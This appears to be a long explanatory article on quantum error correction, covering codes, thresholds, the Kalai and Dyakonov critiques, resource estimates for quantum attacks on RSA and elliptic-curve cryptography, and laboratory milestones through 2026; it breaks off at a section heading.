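Qubits also suffer phase flips, which change b to −b. An unwanted measurement by the environment can cause one. A phase flip on any of the three qubits gives a|000⟩ − b|111⟩, and both checks still show agreement. Using three qubits instead of one also makes this error three times as likely. Gidney (2025) notes in *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM* that all such "repetition codes" have this drawback, which means they can protect a classical bit but not a qubit.

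A Hadamard gate turns bit flips into phase flips and vice versa. A phase flip swaps the states |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, so storing 0 as |+++⟩ and 1 as |−−−⟩ protects against one phase flip. Shor combined this code with the bit-flip code by replacing each of its three qubits with a group of three. Logical 0 is three groups, each in the state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, and logical 1 is three groups, each in the state (|000⟩ − |111⟩)/√2. Six checks inside the groups find bit flips, and two more compare the signs of neighbouring groups to find phase flips. Any error on one qubit is a combination of four cases: no change, a bit flip, a phase flip, and both flips together. Measuring the checks forces the error into one of these cases, so the code can repair any damage to any single qubit.

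Steane's code is based on Richard Hamming's classical code of 1950. Logical 0 is an equal superposition of eight seven-digit strings, such as 0000000, 0001111 and 1010101, and logical 1 is the same with every digit reversed. In every string, positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 contain an even number of 1s. So do positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. If qubit 6 flips, the first two of these checks fail and the third passes. If the three checks are given the values 4, 2 and 1 in that order, the values of the failed checks add up to 6, the position of the error. Repeating the checks with Hadamard gates finds phase flips.

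Both codes have a distance of 3, meaning it takes at least three physical errors to turn one valid logical state into another unnoticed. A code of distance d can correct any set of up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down.

### The threshold theorem

The explanation so far assumes perfect helpers and gates. Dyakonov asked why an engineer who had perfect helpers wouldn't just compute with them. In 1996 Shor showed how to correct errors even when the helpers and gates are faulty. The machine repeats its checks, and the circuits keep any single fault from damaging more than one qubit in a block. A block then fails only when two faults coincide, so a physical error rate of p becomes a logical error rate of roughly cp², where c depends on how many pairs of faults can make the block fail.

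Suppose a code turns an error rate of p into 10,000p². Correction then helps only when p is below 0.01%. This break-even rate is called the threshold, and 0.01% is the figure Quanta Magazine gives for early codes. A machine below the threshold can apply the code repeatedly, encoding each qubit in seven, each of those in seven more, and so on. If p starts at 0.001%, or 10⁻⁵, one layer lowers the error rate to 10⁻⁶, two lower it to 10⁻⁸, and three lower it to 10⁻¹², using 343 data qubits. If p starts at 0.02%, the same layers raise the error rate to 0.04%, 0.16% and 2.6%.

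According to the threshold theorem, a noisy machine can run a computation of any length with as small a chance of failure as the user wants, provided the error rate per operation is below a certain constant. The number of extra qubits and operations grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. John Preskill's 1997 review, *Fault-tolerant quantum computation*, lists proofs by Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or, by Alexei Kitaev, and by Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek, which appeared within about a year of each other.

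The theorem depends on assumptions about noise. The error rate must stay below the threshold however large the machine becomes. Each fault may affect only a few nearby qubits, and faults at different places and times must be independent or nearly so. The machine also needs a constant supply of fresh helper qubits and must run many gates at once. Robert Alicki, Daniel Lidar and Paolo Zanardi questioned whether fast gates, cold helpers and noise without memory can all exist in the same device. The mathematician Kalai (2026), in *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, sympathises with their concern but says it did not persuade the wider field. The proofs are not in dispute, so a sceptic has to argue that real noise breaks the assumptions.

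### The surface code

Error rates in 1990s hardware were far too high to meet a threshold of 0.01%. The surface code, which grew out of Kitaev's work, raised the threshold to about 1%, the figure Sevilla and Riedel use. The value depends on the kind of noise and the software that interprets the checks. *Superconducting processor design optimization for quantum error correction performance* (2023) gives 0.57% under one set of assumptions. The surface code also needs gates only between neighbouring qubits on a flat grid, which suits superconducting chips. According to *An Overview of Josephson Junctions Based QPUs* (2025), such chips do not use Steane-type codes in practice.

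A surface code of distance d stores one logical qubit in a d × d square of data qubits. Another d² − 1 measure qubits sit among them, for a total of 2d² − 1. Each measure qubit repeatedly checks its four neighbours, or two at the edge. Half the checks look for bit flips and half for phase flips. A single flipped qubit in the interior changes the results of the two checks beside it, while a chain of flipped qubits changes only the checks at its two ends. A classical program called a decoder uses these results to work out the most likely set of errors. It fails when errors cover more than half of a path from one edge to the opposite one, because errors on the rest of the path would give the same results and, being fewer, seem more likely.

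A logical error therefore takes about (d + 1)/2 physical errors in the wrong places. This gives the approximate rule

logical error rate ∝ (p / p_threshold)^((d+1)/2).

Each time the code distance d grows by 2, the logical error rate is divided by a factor called Λ (lambda), which is roughly p_threshold/p, where p is the physical error rate. Halving p therefore roughly doubles Λ. When p is above the threshold, Λ is less than 1, and a larger code has a higher logical error rate.

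*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) reports a logical error rate of 0.143% per round of checks at distance 7, with Λ = 2.14. To reach 10⁻¹², the error rate has to fall by a factor of 1.43 billion. The smallest whole power of 2.14 above that factor is 2.14²⁸, so the distance has to increase by 2 28 times, from 7 to 63. The table also shows the result if Λ were 10 and the distance-7 error rate stayed the same.

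| Target error per round | Λ = 2.14 | Λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | d = 27, 1,457 qubits | d = 15, 449 qubits |
| 10⁻⁹ | d = 45, 4,049 qubits | d = 21, 881 qubits |
| 10⁻¹² | d = 63, 7,937 qubits | d = 27, 1,457 qubits |

The Google team's projection for 10⁻⁶ is also 1,457 qubits. The column for Λ = 10 is pessimistic in one respect, because better hardware would improve the distance-7 code too. If the rule held exactly, a code with Λ = 10 could reach 10⁻¹² at distance 21. But real chips may fall short of the rule. When the team deliberately added errors, the logical error rate rose with an exponent about 80% as large as expected. The team suspects that some errors on the chip are correlated.

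A quantum computer needs many more physical qubits if its gate error rate is just below the threshold than if it is well below. For a target logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁸, Sevilla and Riedel's formula gives about 4,000 physical qubits per logical qubit at a gate error rate of 0.1%, and about 47,000 at 0.5%.

Gidney's more optimistic rule of thumb, that quadrupling the physical qubits squares the logical error rate, overstates the improvement. Quadrupling the qubits doubles the code's distance, which roughly doubles the exponent in the error formula. But the formula also has a constant in front, about 0.03 for Google's chip, which stays the same, whereas squaring the whole error rate would square it too. Starting from 0.1%, Gidney's rule gives an error rate of 10⁻¹² after two quadruplings. The full formula with the published Λ gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷ at a distance of about 28, which is more than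 five orders of magnitude higher. His broader point still holds. Error rates fall exponentially as codes grow, so if the number of qubits also grows exponentially over time, a long period of little progress can end abruptly.

### Why computing costs more than storing

These figures are for a logical qubit that only stores data. A computation also needs gates that work on encoded data. The Clifford gates, a family that includes the Hadamard and controlled-NOT gates, are comparatively easy to run on a surface code. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so a useful quantum computer needs at least one gate outside this family. The usual choice is the T gate, which multiplies the amplitude of |1⟩ by ω, a complex number that represents an eighth of a full turn.

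The surface code has no direct way to perform a T gate. Instead, the machine prepares a separate logical qubit in the "magic state" (|0⟩ + ω|1⟩)/√2. It then applies a controlled-NOT gate from the data qubit to the magic qubit and measures the magic qubit. Half the time, this leaves the data qubit in the intended state, a|0⟩ + ωb|1⟩. Otherwise the turn has gone the wrong way, and the machine corrects it with a quarter-turn, which is a Clifford gate. The decoder must first interpret the measurement to determine whether this correction is needed. Google's team warns that if the decoder cannot keep up with the checks, the backlog can make the computation exponentially slower.

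Freshly made magic states are noisy. A standard purification scheme, called distillation, turns 15 of them into one better state, and an error rate of p becomes about 35p³. A rate of 0.1% falls to 3.5 × 10⁻⁸, but each better state takes the qubits and time needed to make 15 noisy ones. For about a decade, specialists expected distillation to account for most of the resources a large machine would need. Van Meter (2026), in *Two physics experiment questions*, says that a series of advances, many of them by Gidney and his collaborators, has since cut the resources required by a factor of about 10,000.

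Another way to use fewer physical qubits is to replace the surface code. Quantum low-density parity-check (qLDPC) codes store several logical qubits in one shared block. Quantum Zeitgeist's *What is Quantum Error Correction?* mentions a code that QuEra, a neutral-atom company, used in January 2026. It holds six logical qubits in 16 physical ones at distance 4, not counting helper qubits. The surface code needs 16 data qubits for one logical qubit at that distance. Each qLDPC check still involves only a few qubits, but they can be far apart. The long-range connections this requires are awkward to wire on a chip and easier to arrange with atoms that lasers can move. It is also harder to compute on one logical qubit without disturbing the others in its block.

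### Kalai: noise that defeats correction

Kalai has argued since 2005 that quantum computers cannot work on a large scale. He accepts quantum mechanics and the threshold theorem, but doubts the assumption that errors are nearly independent. His 2006 conjecture is that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, noise has some chance of scrambling both together. He expects that chance to be about as large as the corresponding error in a two-qubit gate, however the entanglement came about.

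One of Kalai's examples uses three qubits. A gate entangles qubits 1 and 2, another entangles 2 and 3, and measuring qubit 2 leaves 1 and 3 entangled although they never interacted directly. Suppose each gate has a 0.5% chance of scrambling its two qubits. In the standard model, noise jointly scrambles qubits 1 and 3 only when both gates fail, which has a 0.0025% chance of happening. Kalai predicts a chance close to 0.5%, about 200 times as high.

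In an error-correcting code, measurements can bring out entanglement between many, perhaps nearly all, pairs of qubits. Kalai proves in a simplified model that if every pair has a joint error rate of this order, very large groups of qubits must sometimes fail together. At his illustrative rate of 0.5%, at least a third of the qubits would fail together about once in 1,200 rounds. A larger code would not help, because the same proportion of its qubits would fail.

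In a 2012 paper partly prompted by Kalai's conjectures, Preskill proved that the threshold theorem survives correlated noise if interactions weaken quickly enough as they involve more qubits or qubits farther apart. Kalai answers that he doubts they weaken that quickly. He and Greg Kuperberg later proved that error correction can withstand noise that spreads like a disease. To defeat error correction, the noise would have to be correlated with the future as well as the past. Kuperberg considered this a successful rebuttal of Kalai's argument, while Kalai thought it only clarified what his argument required.

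A more basic objection is that noise cannot depend on whether two qubits are entangled. Kalai replies that any physical process that creates entanglement would also bring correlated noise. But he proposes no mechanism, and he originally arrived at the conjecture by asking what kind of noise would make error correction fail. He says the conjecture alone was not a reason for anyone to change their mind about quantum computers. When critics say that it implies absurd noise in, for example, a distance-15 surface code, he concludes that nobody can build a distance-15 code that works well enough. That reply protects the conjecture from theoretical objections, but it also means that building such a code would refute it.

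Kalai has another argument, developed with Guy Kindler, that assumes only ordinary noise and concludes that noisy machines without correction are computationally too weak to produce good error-correcting codes. On this basis he predicted in *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019) that laboratories would fail to demonstrate either good codes or quantum supremacy, meaning a computation beyond the reach of ordinary computers. The mathematics describes what happens as the number of qubits grows at a fixed noise level, but Kalai uses it to conclude how low engineers can push the noise, a step he himself identified as the "weak link" in *Quantum Computers, Predictability, and Free Will* (2022). Google's Λ of 2.14 is evidence against his prediction about codes, though how strong depends on what counts as a "good" code.

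The distance-7 result does not settle the conjecture about correlated noise. That logical qubit fails about once in 700 rounds, more often than the group failures in the example above, so its overall error rate cannot rule them out. At the same Λ, a distance-15 code would fail about once in 15,000 rounds, which would rule out group failures as frequent as those in the example. The pattern of errors could give an answer sooner, and Kalai suggests searching existing check results for rounds in which unusually many checks fail at once.

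### Dyakonov: too many parameters

Dyakonov objected that no engineer could measure or adjust all the continuous quantities in a quantum computer. A thousand qubits have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰⁰, amplitudes. In *Prospects for quantum computing* (2014), he added that no continuous quantity ever has an exact value, so every assumption of the threshold theorem holds only approximately. He wanted a list of how precisely each assumption must hold, and said that no such list existed.

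The count of amplitudes is correct, but engineers control the gates rather than each amplitude, and the number of control signals grows roughly in proportion to the number of qubits. A thousand tossed coins also have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible outcomes, each with its own probability, and nobody has to control each probability. The blog Computer Architecture Today similarly argues that Dyakonov's view would be right for an analog machine, but that a modular digital design keeps the control problems from multiplying.

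The demand for precision is more reasonable. In *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*, written about an earlier paper with similar arguments, Aaronson answered that a small drift in the settings is another source of noise, which the code corrects along with the rest. Preskill, commenting on the post, agreed that theorists should do more to connect their assumptions to realistic noise, but he could not find a concrete objection to error correction in Dyakonov's paper.

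Two errors are fatal to a quantum computation only if they fall in the same small block of qubits, because the machine repairs each block separately. Dyakonov was therefore mistaken when he argued in 2006 that encoding N logical qubits works only if N times the error probability is much less than 1, since otherwise two errors will probably occur somewhere in the machine. The surface code tolerates many errors even within one block, provided they are scattered. In each round of Google's distance-7 experiment, about 9% of the four-qubit checks signalled an error, but the logical qubit failed in only 0.14% of rounds.

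Dyakonov also set a challenge that is easier to judge. He asked theorists for a complete list of operations that would preserve a single qubit for 100 or 1,000 times its natural lifetime using imperfect parts, so that anyone could test the list on a laptop. Researchers now routinely simulate surface codes, and Google's simulations, which used the measured error rates of the chip's components, agreed reasonably well with the experiment. The physical demonstration is still modest by his standard, since the distance-7 qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as the chip's best physical qubit.

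### A prize and a bar

In early February 2012, Aaronson offered $100,000 for a demonstration that would convince him that scalable quantum computing is physically impossible (Yirka, 2012, *Quantum physicist explains $100K offer for proof scaled-up quantum computing is impossible*). The offer grew out of an online debate between Kalai and the physicist Aram Harrow. Aaronson had commented that refuting quantum computing would take more than finding holes in the threshold theorem, and Kalai more or less dared him to back the claim with money. In *Whether or not God plays dice, I do*, Aaronson set no deadline other than his own death and said that he alone would decide whether a demonstration qualified.

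Aaronson wanted a new picture of physics, one that an ordinary computer could simulate efficiently. He reasoned that if nature cannot perform large quantum computations, there should be a reason, and that reason should make nature easier to simulate. Kalai concedes the general point, and expects that the failure of quantum computers would be accompanied by better classical simulations of realistic quantum systems. Aaronson thought the prize presumably did not concern Dyakonov, who claims no such principle. The prize is weak evidence either way, since a messy practical obstacle could stop quantum computers without earning anyone the money.

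Aaronson wrote that by December 2025 the voice in his head wondering whether Kalai was right could "barely be heard". When he told a commenter that circuits with thousands of operations had shown no deviation from theory, Gidney replied with his warning that rare faults can go unnoticed. Google's earlier chips had suffered bursts of errors, which Gidney attributed to high-energy events such as cosmic rays. The bursts kept the error rate of repetition codes from falling below about 10⁻⁶, until a change in circuit design lowered the limit to 10⁻¹⁰. The surface-code experiment would hardly have revealed even the 10⁻⁶ limit. Aaronson replied that he had been careful to leave room for surprises at larger scales.

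Gidney said he would declare victory over Kalai and the other sceptics at about 10⁻¹² errors per logical Clifford operation. At that rate, ordinary failures would be so rare that an unexpected kind would stand out without statistical analysis. He put the chance that at least one group would reach this rate before 2030 at more than 90%. Checking that a machine has reached this rate will take time, because 10¹² rounds of error correction take almost 13 days at Google's 1.1 microseconds per round, and a logical operation usually lasts many rounds.

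More qubits alone may not be enough to meet this standard. Google's limit of 10⁻¹⁰ is a hundred times too high, and it comes from bursts of errors that occurred about once an hour and each affected about 30 neighbouring qubits. The team did not know the cause when it published, but Aaronson noted in *Quantum fault-tolerance milestones dropping like atoms* that it did not appear to be cosmic rays.

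## How large a machine would break today's encryption?

Published designs for a code-breaking quantum computer range from about 10,000 physical qubits to about a million. Nobody has built any of them. They all use Shor's algorithm but differ in the target encryption, the assumed hardware and the time allowed. The figures are resource estimates, which are calculations of how many qubits, operations and hours an algorithm would need on a machine with stated properties.

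### How a resource estimate works

An estimate begins with a circuit for perfect qubits. The designer counts the logical qubits in use at the busiest moment and the Toffoli gates in the whole computation. Toffoli gates matter more than most others because they consume magic states, which take time and space to make. The designer then picks a code distance large enough for the computation to finish without a logical error, and this sets the number of physical qubits behind each logical one. The running time depends on how fast the machine can supply magic states and how long each round of error checks takes (the cycle time).

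Gidney (2025) works through these steps for RSA-2048 in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*. He assumes a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each linked to its four nearest neighbours. He also assumes that every gate has an error rate of 0.1%, a cycle takes one microsecond, and the control electronics take ten microseconds to react to a measurement. His circuit uses about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates, with the gates spread over about nine runs.

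1. **Reliability.** A run lasts about 12 hours, or 43 billion cycles. With up to 1,600 logical qubits, that gives about 7 × 10¹³ chances for one of them to fail. If each chance has a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, 93% of runs finish without a logical error.
2. **Code distance.** Gidney projects that a surface code of distance 25 reaches this rate. Each logical qubit then takes up 1,352 physical qubits, including a border around it.
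3. **Physical qubits.** For most of the run, 1,280 of the logical qubits sit idle, and a denser code stores them at 430 physical qubits each, or 550,400 in total. Another 131 in active use need 177,112. A work area with six magic-state factories needs 170,352. The total is 897,864, which Gidney rounds up to a million.
4. **Time.** Together the factories supply one Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds, so the 700 million gates in a run take almost five hours. Clearing away intermediate results adds to this, and Gidney arrives at about 12 hours per run, or just under five days for all nine.

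(Gidney's own formula gives 152 active qubits, not 131, which would add about 28,000 physical qubits.)

The second step is the most demanding for the hardware. At the Λ of 2.14 that Google measured on its 2024 chip, a distance-25 code would fail about once in 660,000 rounds, but Gidney's design requires one failure in 10¹⁵ rounds. Reaching that rate at the same Λ would take a distance of 81 and about ten times as many physical qubits per active logical qubit, so a million qubits like those on the 2024 chip would not be enough.

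### From a billion qubits to under a million

In 2012 the same task seemed to need a machine a thousand times larger. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) lists earlier estimates and their assumptions. One estimate, by Austin Fowler and colleagues, assumed the same gate error rate and cycle time as Gidney and Ekerå's, but faster control electronics. The last column below shows the size of the whole job, measured as physical qubits multiplied by days of running time.

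| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Toffoli gates | Qubit-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | 340 billion | 1,100 million |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | About 8 hours | 2.7 billion | 5.9 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | 0.9 million | 4.6 days | 6.5 billion | 4.1 million |

The estimated number of qubits needed fell about a thousandfold in 13 years, or ten halvings at one every 1.3 years. The latest drop, from 20 million to one million, took six years, or 1.4 years per halving. Starting instead from a 2010 estimate of 620 million qubits, with a faster cycle time, would raise the average to 1.6 years.

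Gidney and Ekerå got most of their reduction from doing less arithmetic. They merged several multiplications into one by looking up precomputed tables, and used a variant of Shor's algorithm that needs a quarter fewer multiplications. They also represented numbers in a form that makes each addition take less computation, and split long numbers into pieces that the machine can add in parallel. Their design had far fewer Toffoli gates to supply, so it needed 28 magic-state factories, compared with about 1,200 in the 2012 design.

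The 2025 drop began with a method that Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher published in 2024. Earlier circuits had to hold at least one number as long as the one being factored. The new method works with remainders instead. For example, dividing 8 by the primes 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders of 2, 3 and 1, and dividing 9 leaves 0, 4 and 2. Multiplying each pair of remainders and dividing by the same prime again leaves 0, 2 and 2. The only number below 3 × 5 × 7 = 105 with those remainders is 72, which is 8 × 9. A quantum computer can therefore work with small numbers, one prime at a time, and reuse the same qubits for each prime. Gidney's version uses about 20,000 primes of 21 bits each and keeps only an approximate, 33-bit result. The 1,280 idle qubits hold the exponent, which this method cannot compress.

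The original method needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates, and Gidney reduced that about 300-fold. He also used the denser storage code and a more efficient way of preparing magic states, called cultivation, which shrank each factory from 15 by 8 surface-code squares to 3 by 4. In *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, Schrottenloher (2026) attributes a factor of about four in the 2025 drop to better circuits. The remaining factor of five came from the physical design.

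Much of that drop came from accepting a longer running time in exchange for fewer qubits. Qubit-days fell almost 200-fold between 2012 and 2019, but only by about 30% between 2019 and 2025, because Gidney chose settings that favour a small machine over a fast one. That is sensible if qubits are the scarce resource, but extrapolating the qubit count alone overestimates how quickly the whole job is getting easier. The trend also cannot continue indefinitely. At one halving every 1.3 years, the count would fall below 1,400 around 2037, leaving less than one physical qubit for each of Gidney's logical qubits.

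### Elliptic curves are an easier target

Bitcoin and much of the internet's secure traffic rely on elliptic-curve encryption. A user picks a secret number k and publishes the point reached by adding a standard point on the curve to itself k times. Recovering k from that point is a discrete logarithm problem, which Shor's algorithm also solves. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys that are equally hard for ordinary computers to break, so a quantum computer can attack them with fewer operations.

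*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Google, estimates that breaking Bitcoin's 256-bit curve would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, under hardware assumptions similar to Gidney's. One version of the circuit uses 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another uses 1,450 and 70 million. At 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, the first would take 23 minutes and the second 18. The lowest gate count published before this was about 200 million, in a design with about 9 million physical qubits.

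The machine can do half of the work before it knows which key to attack, leaving 9 to 12 minutes of work once it does. Those minutes matter because a Bitcoin payment reveals a public key about ten minutes, on average, before the network records the payment. A thief who needs nine minutes would finish before the payment is recorded about 41% of the time. A machine that needs days could attack only keys that have been exposed for longer, such as those protecting 1.7 million bitcoin held under an early type of address.

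Four other groups published designs in 2026 that use fewer physical qubits:

- Webster, Berent and colleagues (2026), in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, keep superconducting qubits but replace the surface code with qLDPC codes. They work at Iceberg Quantum, a company in Sydney.
- Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, use similar codes on neutral atoms. Most of them work at Oratomic, a Californian company.
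- Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026), in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, designed a trapped-ion machine for the company IonQ.
- *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* is mainly the work of the French company Alice & Bob, which bases its design on a special superconducting circuit, the cat qubit.

| Design | Target | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware assumed |
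|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | Superconducting, 4 neighbours per qubit, 1 µs cycle |
| Pinnacle | RSA-2048 | 98,000 | About a month | Superconducting, 10 neighbours per qubit, 1 µs cycle |
| Oratomic | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | Neutral atoms, 1 ms cycle, up to 1,160 Toffoli gates at once |
| Oratomic | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | 10 days | Neutral atoms, 1 ms cycle, up to 130 Toffoli gates at once |
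| Oratomic | 256-bit curve | 11,961 | 264 days | Neutral atoms, 1 ms cycle, one Toffoli gate at a time |
| IonQ | 256-bit curve | 19,397 | 25.7 days | Trapped ions, 63% chance of success |
| Alice & Bob | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits with almost no bit flips, 1 µs cycle |
| Alice & Bob | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | About an hour | The same |

### What the smaller machines give up

The atom and ion designs use fewer qubits but run for much longer. Google's design needs about 7,000 qubit-days to break an elliptic-curve key, while the 26,000-atom design needs 260,000 and IonQ's needs about 500,000. Each run of IonQ's machine succeeds only 63% of the time, so breaking a key would take about 41 days on average.

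The headline figure of 10,000 atoms comes from a 9,739-atom design that would take about 900 days to break one elliptic-curve key, as implied by the formulas in Cain and colleagues' paper. For RSA-2048, the same formulas give about 27 years on 13,255 atoms. The faster versions assume that the machine can carry out many logical operations at once, using a technique that researchers have simulated for only about ten simultaneous measurements. Cain and colleagues, who call those estimates preliminary, also assume a cycle of one millisecond, while a recent experiment on a smaller system took several.

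Pinnacle keeps the fast superconducting cycle, but each of its qubits has to interact with ten others, and the wiring no longer fits on a flat grid. Babbush and colleagues object that nobody has simulated its codes extensively or found efficient decoders for them. They think a machine with half a million qubits and simple wiring would be more feasible to build. Google builds chips of that kind, so its researchers have a stake in the argument, but anyone can check that extensive simulations are missing.

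Alice & Bob's design is both small and fast, but it depends on the boldest hardware assumption. A cat qubit stores 0 and 1 as two opposite phases of an oscillating electromagnetic field. Adding photons to the field makes bit flips exponentially rarer, while phase flips increase only in proportion to the number of photons. The error-correcting code can then focus on phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits. For RSA-2048, the estimate assumes a cat qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips. The team acknowledges that even two months would be far beyond anything measured so far. If bit flips came about once an hour, the design would need an extra layer of correction and about 45,000 qubits. The elliptic-curve figure is rougher than the one for RSA-2048, the only case the team worked out down to individual physical qubits.

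### Why there may be little warning

Google's Willow chip has 105 qubits, and the company's own design needs almost 5,000 times as many. IonQ's design needs about 200 times as many ions as Quantinuum's Helios has. The machines that compute with neutral atoms have only about 500 of them. Laboratories have trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array, more than half the number in the smallest design, but have not computed with that array. The gap in operations is wider still. Today's machines manage thousands of two-qubit gates, while the least demanding circuit in the table needs about 40 million error-corrected Toffoli gates.

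Babbush and colleagues argue that quantum computing advances in jumps, as builders get error rates below a code's threshold or learn to link separate modules into one machine. The machines may therefore not close these gaps gradually, breaking longer and longer keys along the way. A team might solve all of these engineering problems before it can break even a 32-bit key. After that, a 256-bit key would mostly require more of the same hardware, and could follow soon. *Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025) proposes to track gradual progress with a ladder of elliptic-curve problems from 6 bits up to Bitcoin's 256, but Babbush and colleagues argue that such a ladder may give no useful warning.

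How soon a machine that breaks 32-bit keys could be expanded to break 256-bit keys depends on how easily its hardware can grow. Google's circuits use about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of the key, so the longer key takes eight times as many. If the number of Toffoli gates grows as the cube of the key length, it rises about 500-fold, which also requires a somewhat larger code distance. A company with a working production line might build the larger machine quickly, but one that has to redesign its refrigerators and wiring could take years.

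Another reason Babbush and colleagues doubt the ladder is that the leading groups may stop publishing. They therefore say that by the time someone publicly breaks a 32-bit key, it could already be too late to switch to safer encryption, and that the public might first learn of a code-breaking machine through thefts of cryptocurrency. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues concede that progress could be abrupt and that teams may keep results to themselves, but still call their ladder "the best early warning we can maintain and audit".

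### The circuits Google kept secret

Google held back part of its results. Gidney (2026) writes in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that he had found a way to cut the resources needed to attack elliptic curves tenfold and planned to publish it, as he had with earlier improvements. This time, others objected that if code-breaking machines were only a few years away, some companies would not replace their encryption in time, and the details might help attackers more than defenders. As a compromise, in March 2026 the team published the size of its circuits and a zero-knowledge proof that they existed. Babbush and Neven (2026) write in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had consulted the US government, and they urge other research teams to do the same.

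A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Google wrote a program that takes a secret circuit, tests it on about 9,000 inputs, and counts its qubits and gates. The program derived the test inputs from the circuit, so the team could not simply pick inputs that worked. An ordinary computer can run these tests because the circuit only manipulates ordinary bits when given one definite input at a time. Cryptographic software then produced a short proof that some circuit had passed. The proof covered only the addition of two points on the curve, which the full attack repeats 28 times. It did not cover the conversion to 500,000 physical qubits, which depends on the hardware assumptions.

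Two weeks later, the security company Trail of Bits produced a proof that passed Google's checks and appeared to show a better circuit, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The circuit actually used almost 6 million Toffoli gates. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes the two bugs in Google's program that allowed this. Malformed instructions made the program run Toffoli gates without counting them. The program also let a gate use the same qubit as input and output, which erases the qubit, something no real quantum gate can do. Google fixed the program, and its estimates were unaffected. But readers who had accepted Google's proof were relying on the program's code as well as on the cryptography.

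The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June, Schrottenloher published complete circuits with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. Gidney said that the key idea was a multiplication technique Google had already published in a paper on a different algorithm, and that the team had not expected the secret to survive the year. He now thinks "we should just publish openly," because such proofs draw attention to a problem, reveal that a solution exists, and identify the people who know it.

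The attention also led to a public contest to improve the circuits, described in *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026). More than a hundred people took part, many of them using AI agents to propose and test changes. The score was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best entry had 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates, a score less than half of Google's. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the rules let entries take one of the two points as ordinary data, which a real attack cannot do. A version adapted for a real attack needs 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, and its score is still about a third below Google's.

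These gains would shorten an attack more than they would shrink the machine. Google's design needs only about 25,000 of its 500,000 physical qubits to make magic states, so using fewer Toffoli gates mainly saves time. Reducing the number of logical qubits would save more hardware, and a separate contest entry uses 813, about 30% fewer than Google's smallest circuit.

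## Which error-correction milestones have been reached?

By December 2026, laboratories had built logical qubits that outlast their best physical qubits, shown that a larger code can make a logical qubit more reliable, and run circuits on dozens of logical qubits at once, mostly in separate experiments. The announcements are hard to compare because the term "logical qubit" covers qubits with different levels of protection against errors. Quantinuum's Helios, for example, has 98 physical qubits. At its launch in November 2025, the company announced 94 logical qubits in one experiment, which could detect errors but not correct them, and 48 in another. In October 2026, a team used 73 of Helios's physical qubits to make a single logical qubit that could correct any three errors at once.

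### Logical circuits and larger codes, 2023–2024

In February 2023 Google reported an early sign that a larger code could reduce errors. A distance-5 surface code on 49 superconducting qubits failed in 2.9% of rounds, compared with an average of 3.0% for distance-3 codes on the same chip. The small gain meant the hardware was close to the threshold, where adding qubits barely changes the error rate.

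That December, a team from Harvard, MIT and QuEra ran circuits on many lightly protected logical qubits made from neutral atoms. According to *What quantum computer to buy?* (2026), the machine used up to 280 physical qubits, and its largest circuits had 48 logical qubits, 228 logical two-qubit gates and 48 CCZ gates. A CCZ gate acts on three qubits and, like the T gate, lies outside the easily simulated Clifford family. Each block of eight atoms held three logical qubits at distance 2, enough to detect one error but not to correct it. In a separate test, a logical two-qubit gate became more accurate as the surface code grew from distance 3 to 7. The team did not run repeated rounds of error checks, which a long computation would need.

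Microsoft and Quantinuum followed in April 2024 with four logical qubits on 30 trapped ions. They advertised error rates 800 times lower than those of the physical qubits. The code behind that figure stores two logical qubits in 12 ions, and its improvement ranged from 4.7-fold to 800-fold, depending on how the team discarded runs.

Google's August 2024 experiment was the first of these to get clearly below the threshold with repeated correction. The team made one logical qubit from 101 physical ones, the count that Naru News' *What is a logical qubit?* also gives. Of these, 49 held the data, 48 ran the checks and four cleared up leakage, a fault in which a qubit slips into a state that is neither 0 nor 1. Increasing the distance from 3 to 5 to 7 gave the 2.14-fold improvement already described, in runs of up to hundreds of rounds. In a companion experiment at distance 5, a decoder kept pace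 with the chip for up to a million rounds, or about a second. In both experiments, the logical qubit only held its state.

### Atoms and ions in 2025

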